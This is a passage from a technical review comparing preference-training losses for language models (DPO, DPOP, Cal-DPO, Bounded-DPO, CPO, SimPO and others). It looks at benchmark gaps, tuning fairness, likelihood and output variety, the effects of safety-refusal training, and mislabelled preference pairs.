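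The MT-Bench gaps look large. Bounded-DPO leads DPO by 0.59, and the standard error of a difference would be about 0.28 if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5. Nearly all of that lead comes from the first turn of each conversation, where Bounded-DPO scored 5.22 and DPO scored 4.11. In the second turn, they scored 2.86 and 2.79.

Bounded-DPO came first on both the 7B and the Llama model. If the four losses were equally good, that would happen only one time in 16, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But better tuning could explain the lead, and the paper's additional runs provide evidence about that.

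### What the tuning runs show

Cho and colleagues tuned the rival losses a fair amount, trying eight values of alpha and three of lambda on the small Qwen model, compared with five mixing weights for Bounded-DPO. The table summarizes the IFEval scores.

| Loss | Settings | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with NLL | alpha from 0.01 to 10 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| DPOP | lambda of 5, 50 and 500 | 24.9 | 25.8 | 26.5 |
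| Bounded-DPO | mixing weight from 0.1 to 0.9 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 27.2 |

The averages are practically the same, though they are crude because the ranges include settings few developers would pick, such as a lambda of 500. Still, Bounded-DPO's lead on this model depends on one mixing weight, 0.5, and its next-best weight scored 26.0. Cho and colleagues don't describe a validation set separate from the benchmark, so choosing the best weight after seeing the results probably inflates Bounded-DPO's score somewhat.

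The Bounded-DPO paper reports that Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every mixing weight. That is true on GSM8K, but on IFEval, Bounded-DPO's lowest score across the five weights is 24.7, below DPO's 25.25 in the paper's main table. The claim therefore holds on IFEval only if the DPO run in that comparison scored below 24.7.

The variation across alpha values looks like noise. The score is 26.3 at an alpha of 0.1, 23.9 at 0.25 and 25.6 at 0.5, and a real effect of the weight should be smoother. The standard deviation of the eight scores is 0.8 points. If most of that is variation between training runs, it alone could produce many of the gaps in the IFEval rows.

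The same results count against the argument that alpha is hard to set. Across a thousandfold range, seven of the eight scores lie within 1.4 points of each other. The highest score came from an alpha of 10, even though the loss contours had suggested that the supervised term would overwhelm everything else at that value. The main table uses an alpha of 1, which scored 0.7 points lower. These results cover only one model and one benchmark, though, and a heavily weighted supervised term could do more harm elsewhere.

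Cho and colleagues picked the learning rate (from two values) and the number of epochs separately for each loss, but list a beta of 0.1 for all of them. Beta is plain DPO's only setting for controlling how far the model moves from the reference model, so fixing it may put plain DPO at a disadvantage.

### Cal-DPO on summaries, dialogue and film reviews

Xiao and colleagues compared the losses on three text-generation tasks. For the first two, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared its outputs with those of the supervised model and with the chosen responses in the dataset, and the table averages the two win rates. In the third task, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from IMDb. The reward is a classifier's log odds that the review is positive, and a lower perplexity under GPT-2 means more fluent text.

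| Measure | DPO | DPO with NLL | DPOP | CPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate (%) | 64.4 | 62.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| Dialogue, win rate (%) | 64.3 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Reviews, reward | 0.617 | 0.627 | 0.632 | – | 0.645 |
| Reviews, perplexity | 34.21 | 34.08 | 35.58 | – | 32.31 |

Cal-DPO comes first in every row. CPO, the reference-free loss developed for machine translation, is second on both tasks where it appears.

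Whether these gaps exceed sampling error depends on how many prompts GPT-4 judged. If it judged 500, the standard error of the difference between two win rates near 60% would be 3.1 points. Cal-DPO's 8.8-point lead over the NLL version on dialogue would be clear, but its leads of 1.2 and 1.5 points over CPO would be too small to distinguish from chance. Plain DPO's 4-point lead over the NLL version on dialogue would be doubtful, because a gap of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 1,200 prompts.

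Preference training has a small effect on the review rewards in this task, and the differences between losses are smaller still. If the rewards are read as log odds, 0.645 corresponds to a 66% chance that the review is positive, compared with 63% for the supervised model's 0.539. Reinforcement learning reached 0.626, about the same as DPO with the NLL term.

The tuning is less transparent than in the Qwen experiments. Xiao and colleagues list the betas they searched for Cal-DPO, but for the baselines they give neither the search ranges nor the final alpha and lambda, so it's unclear whether the NLL version lost because of the NLL term itself or because of the weight chosen for it.

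DPOP and the NLL version are also missing from their largest experiment, on UltraFeedback with a 7-billion-parameter model. That experiment included GSM8K, the benchmark on which Pang and colleagues reported the NLL term's biggest gain. CPO scored 33.1% on GSM8K, close to Cal-DPO and far above DPO. The hinge loss, which has no supervised term in that comparison, did just as well, so CPO's supervised term may not explain its score. CPO and the hinge loss both scored 4 to 6 points below DPO on ARC.

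### Higher likelihood and higher scores

Guo and colleagues report both the chosen responses' rewards and the benchmark scores for their Mistral model. They compared DPO with NCA and PRO, which both kept the chosen reward positive, but did not test DPOP or the NLL term. The table adds KTO and the measures not covered earlier.

| Measure (%) | DPO | KTO | NCA | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, uncorrected | 19.8 | 14.6 | 13.4 | 19.6 |
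| TruthfulQA | 43.5 | 41.0 | 42.4 | 43.8 |
| GPQA | 32.0 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| HellaSwag | 64.1 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| MATH | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of these four, ARC and IFEval (without AlpacaEval) | 36.9 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 38.6 |
| The same average without IFEval | 40.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 40.5 |

The last row makes me doubt that keeping the probability of chosen responses high improves a model in general. PRO's 1.7-point lead over DPO in the average comes almost entirely from IFEval. Without that benchmark, PRO and DPO are level, and NCA is a point behind both even though it keeps the chosen responses likely.

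DPO also beats NCA by 6.4 points in the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate, a gap of more than three standard errors. Correcting for answer length shrinks the lead to about one point, so most of the original lead probably reflects the judge's bias toward longer answers. The tuning was reasonably even, since every loss was tested with the same five betas. The reward curves and the best scores may come from different betas, which slightly weakens the link between them.

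PRO and Cal-DPO beat DPO on IFEval by about 10 points, while Bounded-DPO's lead was never more than 2. Differences in the starting models may explain this. The small Qwen model started at 23%, while both Mistral-based models started at around 3% and had a lot of room to improve. An anchored loss may help models that weak learn the format of good answers faster. Cho and colleagues give no starting scores for the larger Qwen model or the Llama model, so the tables don't show how much any of the losses improved those models.

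### Why the log-likelihood term wins some tests and loses others

The five rows for the Qwen and Llama models, plus the summaries, dialogues and review rewards, make eight comparisons. DPO with the NLL term beat plain DPO in three and lost in five. DPOP won four and lost four against plain DPO. It beat the NLL version in seven of the eight, the most consistent result between losses that neither group of authors had a stake in. This is mild evidence, because some of the rows probably share the same trained models and most of the gaps are within noise.

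All of this seems hard to reconcile with the 11-point gain on GSM8K that Pang and colleagues got from the term. The term's effect probably depends partly on how good the chosen responses are compared with what the model would write anyway. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, the plain DPO model's answers won most of their comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, so a term that pulls the model toward those responses pulls it toward text that the judge rates lower. By contrast, Pang and colleagues' chosen solutions all had the right answer, while their starting model got 44% of the test problems wrong.

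CPO doesn't fit this explanation. It also imitates the chosen responses, with a fixed weight of 1, yet its dialogue win rate was 7.5 points higher than that of DPO with the NLL term. Unlike DPO, CPO has no reference model, which changes how long the comparison term keeps pushing on each pair. One method may also have been tuned more carefully than the other. An imitation term evidently doesn't have to hurt dialogue performance, but it is unclear which of these differences explains CPO's higher win rate.

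The weight on the imitation term could also matter. Xiao and colleagues cite the loss from Pang and colleagues, and may have copied its alpha of 1 and its averaging over tokens. If so, at a beta of 0.1, the term would start at half the strength of DPO's push on a 40-token summary, compared with a tenth on a 200-token math solution. If they summed over tokens instead, it would start at 20 times DPO's push. Either way, imitation would count for much more than it did in the math experiments.

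The starting model only partly explains these results. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen responses before preference training, as did Xiao and colleagues for dialogue, which left the model less to learn from the NLL term. But Pang and colleagues still saw a gain from the term on GSM8K after such fine-tuning.

That leaves the data and the size of the model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on its own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, which closely resemble the test. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on solutions it hadn't written, to a broader set of problems. Its scores with and without the term differ by only seven test problems, which is too few to show that the term hurts math but makes a gain anywhere near 11 points very unlikely in that setup. In the experiments described earlier that tested the term as a side question, it mostly brought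 no gain or a loss, also on models and data unlike those of Pang and colleagues.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Every loss should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs. All three groups did this, but they were less careful to tune every loss equally. Plain DPO should get as many tuning trials as the new method, with beta among the settings searched, and the settings should be chosen using prompts outside the benchmark. For the NLL term, the search should cover its strength relative to DPO's gradient, not just alpha.

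The experiment should include supervised training on the chosen responses. If that does as well as DPO with the NLL term, training against the rejected responses adds nothing. The experiment should also be run once on the model's own responses and once on those of other models, since this difference in source is one of the likelier reasons for the conflicting results. The results should include answer lengths, KL divergences, and the log-probability of chosen responses that the model hasn't trained on, all measured on the same runs as the scores. Without that log-probability, one can't tell whether the winning loss works by keeping those responses likely.

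The comparison also needs enough prompts and runs to detect small differences. If two models disagree on 15% of prompts, measuring a 1-point gap with a standard error of half a point would take about 6,000 prompts, 11 times as many as IFEval has. If scores vary between runs by the 0.8 points seen in the alpha results, each loss would also need about six runs. Six runs per loss is practical for small models. One UltraFeedback run with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model took Cho and colleagues about six hours on four consumer graphics cards, so six runs of each of the four losses would take around six days, plus tuning time.

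## What does keeping chosen responses likely cost?

Keeping the chosen response likely helps only if that response is at least as good as what the model would otherwise write. Yuan and colleagues say it should become more likely when a strong model wrote it for a smaller one to learn from, or when it is a human demonstration, such as a math solution. They consider the ideal behaviour unclear when both responses come from models still in training, as in early work on human feedback. In that case, an anchor can limit the model's improvement. Anchors may also have other drawbacks, which vary among the four kinds.

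### Imitating mediocre responses

Suppose the current model answers a prompt well 70% of the time, and a reliable judge picks the better of two responses. If the current model wrote both, the chosen one is good 91% of the time. If an older model that answers well only 40% of the time wrote them, the chosen one is good 64% of the time. Imitating the chosen responses perfectly would therefore raise the current model's rate of good answers from 70% to 91% with the first dataset, but lower it to 64% with the second. In both datasets, the comparisons favour good responses over poor ones.

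In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested how much the source of the responses matters for plain DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts and used the same reward model to rank the responses in each run. Replacing other models' responses with the model's own raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 20.8% to 23.7%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder prompts, from 13.6% to 17.6%. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from longer answers, because the answers there grew by about 27% and the benchmark doesn't correct for length.

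These runs had no anchor, but the source of the responses should matter for anchors too. If the chosen response is the best of several samples from the model, imitating it makes the model write its better answers more often. That is fairly safe, though it can't teach the model to write anything new. If other models wrote the responses, an anchor can teach the model more but also do more harm.

A constant pull such as the NLL term has this drawback most directly, because it continues however good the model's own answers have become. DPOP's floor penalizes moving away from mediocre text but doesn't pull the model toward it. If a change of style makes each token of a 200-token chosen response 5% less likely, the log-ratio falls to about -10 and the penalty becomes substantial, even if the new style is better.

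Fixed targets limit how much the model is trained to imitate the chosen responses. At a beta of 0.1, Cal-DPO's squared error term stops raising the chosen log-ratio once it reaches the target of +5.

Limiting the rejected side can also have this drawback, even though the limit adds no upward push of its own. Once the rejected response has become unlikely, Bounded-DPO amounts to supervised training on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the chosen log-ratio rises. With a mixing weight of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, the training weight falls to 0.01 only when the chosen log-ratio reaches about +21.

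Newer evidence suggests that the effect of the upward push changes during training. Wang and colleagues studied plain DPO runs on UltraFeedback with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At each checkpoint, they estimated whether the upward and downward parts of the update moved the model toward the fully trained model's answers. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the upward part contributed most of the movement toward those answers. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the upward part helped at first but later moved the model away from its final answers, while the downward part did the reverse.

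An NLL term makes up a growing share of the update over the same period, so it could weaken any effect that lowering the likelihood of rejected responses has on unfamiliar prompts. It is unclear whether that would be a loss, because Wang and colleagues did not take the pattern as evidence that the final answers were better or worse.

### Less varied output

Because the NLL term rewards memorizing the one chosen response to each prompt, it can also make the output less varied. If a short answer has 100 equally good wordings and the model writes each 1% of the time, the term keeps raising the probability of the chosen wording and lowering the combined probability of the other 99. Repeated passes over the data make this worse.

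Cal-DPO's target can have the same effect on short answers. If the chosen wording starts at 1%, its log-ratio can't reach +5, so training keeps pushing its probability up. For a long response that starts with a log-probability of -250, the same target raises it only to -245, and the model still almost never writes that exact text. In both cases, DPOP's penalty stops once the chosen response is as likely as it was under the reference model.

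The most direct evidence on likelihood and variety comes from *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by Shi, Land and colleagues (2024). They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each loss. During training, they tracked the average token log-likelihood of held-out chosen responses. They also used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 433 prompts with a competitor's, and converted the difference in scores into a win probability.

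Win probability was highest when chosen responses were moderately likely, and it did not peak where the gap between chosen and rejected responses was widest. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a quadratic curve fit the results better than a straight line, with a typical error 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. Lower likelihood also went with more varied word sequences across the model's answers, which Shi and colleagues credit for better performance on new prompts.

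*SimPO* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a loss that requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a set margin. Raising the margin lowered the average likelihood of the chosen responses. As the margin increased, the win rate rose and then fell, although the model kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs.

Part of the hump in Shi and colleagues' results may only reflect the length of training. Early on, the chosen responses are still near their starting likelihood and the model has barely improved. Later, their likelihood has fallen and the model is better, but eventually it trains too long and gets worse. The best results would then fall in the middle even if likelihood had no effect of its own. The peak learning rates were also high, at least ten times the one Shen and colleagues used. Under DPO and IPO, the runs with the widest gaps could deteriorate after 1,000 steps,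 about half a pass through UltraFeedback.

Their runs with an added NLL term are better evidence because in those runs they changed the likelihood on purpose. They combined three betas with four weights on the term. The term barely affected the win probability when it barely affected the chosen responses' likelihood. When it raised that likelihood, variety followed the same trend as before, and the win probability was sometimes lower. The term therefore seems to let developers control the likelihood, which they can set too high as well as too low.

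Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far. The first is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first, then often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability. They take this fall to mean that the model has begun to favour tokens that don't appear in the chosen responses.

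The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the text more random and can lead the model to mix languages. This happened with the hinge loss, which already included a smooth version of a floor on the chosen response's probability, so such a floor does not always prevent the problem. Shi and colleagues suggest using the two signs to stop training early or to adjust the weight of the NLL term during training. The variety of word sequences alone would be a poor guide, because it kept increasing after the win probability had begun to fall.

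Less variety can also come with better factual recall. Models that gave chosen responses a higher likelihood scored higher on two sets of trivia questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The scoring counts shared words, so it favours short answers. When asked where Dakar is, one model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while another gave a correct full sentence and scored 8.7%. But the trend was similar when GPT-4o judged correctness on Natural Questions instead, so brevity doesn't explain all of the improvement.

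### Weaker gains in chat

*SimPO* compares many preference losses on chat, and four of them contain a supervised term: CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which also ranks responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0. The Base models were trained on responses from UltraFeedback, and the Instruct models were trained on responses they had generated themselves.

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
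|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

All four losses with a supervised term score below DPO in every column. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is under 2 points, so the gaps of 9 to 13 points on Llama 3 Instruct are too large to be sampling error. On Arena-Hard, the same four losses score below DPO in three settings but above it on Mistral Instruct. Arena-Hard has no length correction, and CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than the SimPO models' answers, which may explain some of the difference.

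IPO and KTO have no supervised term and also trail DPO in every column, so that term may not be why the four losses trail DPO. The four losses also differ from DPO in other ways, most importantly because they have no reference model.

SimPO without length normalization is a closer comparison. Its loss is nearly the same as CPO's without the supervised term, except that it keeps the required margin. This version scored 11.9% on Mistral Base, about 2 points above CPO, and 19.1% on Mistral Instruct, almost 5 points below CPO. The supervised term may therefore have hurt when the training responses came from other models and helped when they came from the model itself, which would fit the argument about mediocre data. But two runs aren't enough to establish this, especially since they also differ from CPO in the margin.

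These results are from 2024 and concern only constant pulls. Guo and colleagues later tested fixed targets and found no comparable loss in length-controlled win rates.

### Incomplete protection

An anchor can keep the chosen response likely without correcting what the model learns from the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* tested this on safety training, with chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and both were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made them refuse less often.

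The experiment compared two remedies. One added a supervised term, using whichever weight out of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The other kept the plain DPO loss but trained only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar in the model's internal representations. The supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed.

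| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | -59.2 | -48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | -45.7 | -27.7 |

Training on filtered pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, but the resulting models still refused more often than those trained with the supervised term. The filter mostly keeps pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. When the chosen refusal in such a pair loses probability, other refusals can gain it. The supervised term helps keep the chosen refusal likely, but when both responses in a pair refuse, training still pushes down the rejected refusal.

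About 370 prompts were available for training, so the 5% filtered set had only about 18 pairs, fewer than the batch size of 32. If these runs also made a single pass, they took one update, compared with about 12 on the full set, so some of the benefit could come from shorter training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

Anchors on the chosen response, whether constant pulls, floors or targets, don't control which other responses gain probability. A limit on the rejected side would address the cause more directly here, because it would weaken the push against the second refusal, but the experiment didn't include one. Unlike anchoring, filtering discards data, at least 85% of it. That may be acceptable when a few clear examples are enough to teach refusal, but much less so for general chat.

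### Swapped labels

Suppose an annotator mistakenly labels the poor response as chosen and the good one as rejected. The model has already learned the right order from other pairs, with a log-ratio of -20 for the poor response and +10 for the good one. At a beta of 0.1, the margin on the mislabelled pair is -3. DPO's weight on a pair grows as its margin falls, so this pair gets 95% of the maximum weight.

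The middle columns of the table show the resulting pushes. Cal-DPO's are best compared within its own row because its loss has a different scale. The last column covers a different case, in which many people judge the same pair and 20% of them pick the poor response. It assumes the responses are long enough for their log-ratios to move freely.

| Loss | Push on the poor response | Push on the good response | Log-ratios at the minimum with 20% wrong labels |
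|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.095 | -0.095 | 13.9 apart, at any level |
| DPO with NLL, alpha 0.05 (summed) | +0.145 | -0.095 | No minimum, both keep rising |
| DPOP, lambda 5 | +0.60 | -0.10 | 13.9 apart, neither below 0 |
| Cal-DPO | +51 | -31 | -2.9 (poor), +2.9 (good) |
| Bounded-DPO, mixing weight 0.5 | +0.095 | -0.095 | No minimum, both keep rising |
| MinorDPO | +0.095 | -0.095 | 13.9 apart, neither below 0 |

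A single swapped label affects DPOP the worst. Training has correctly made the poor response unlikely, so DPOP's penalty applies and pushes that response up more than six times as hard as DPO does. When 80% of the labels are correct, DPO's loss is lowest at $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, a margin of about 1.39, and the poor response can be far below its reference level. If even a small share of labels is wrong, the poor response cannot be far below that level at the minimum of DPOP's loss, because the penalty protects every response that someone has chosen, even by mistake.

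Limiting the downward push on rejected responses doesn't protect the good response from wrong labels while it is more likely than under the reference model. If wrong labels push it below that level, MinorDPO stops pushing it down and Bounded-DPO soon almost stops. Neither method weakens the upward push on the poor response, so MinorDPO's minimum has the same floor as DPOP's.

Cal-DPO handles mixed labels best because opposite targets partly cancel. A response that wins 80% of the time has an average target of $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$, and the preference term changes this only slightly. Wrong labels weaken what the model learns about both responses but don't remove the limits on them.

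The problem with the NLL term is easiest to see with short answers. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each one word long, which the reference model generates equally often, and 20% of the labels are wrong. The table shows how often the model would generate the poor answer at the minimum of each loss, with a beta of 0.1.

| Loss | Frequency of the poor answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | About 1 in a million |
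| DPO with NLL, alpha 0.05 | 0.02% |
| DPO with NLL, alpha 0.1 | 1.1% |
| DPO with NLL, alpha 1 | 17% |
| Supervised training alone | 20% |

When a clear majority of annotators prefer one response, DPO with a small beta makes the model almost certain to favor it, whereas imitating the chosen responses reproduces the annotators' error rate. On long responses, the harm from one wrong label depends on whether the code sums the NLL term over tokens or averages it.
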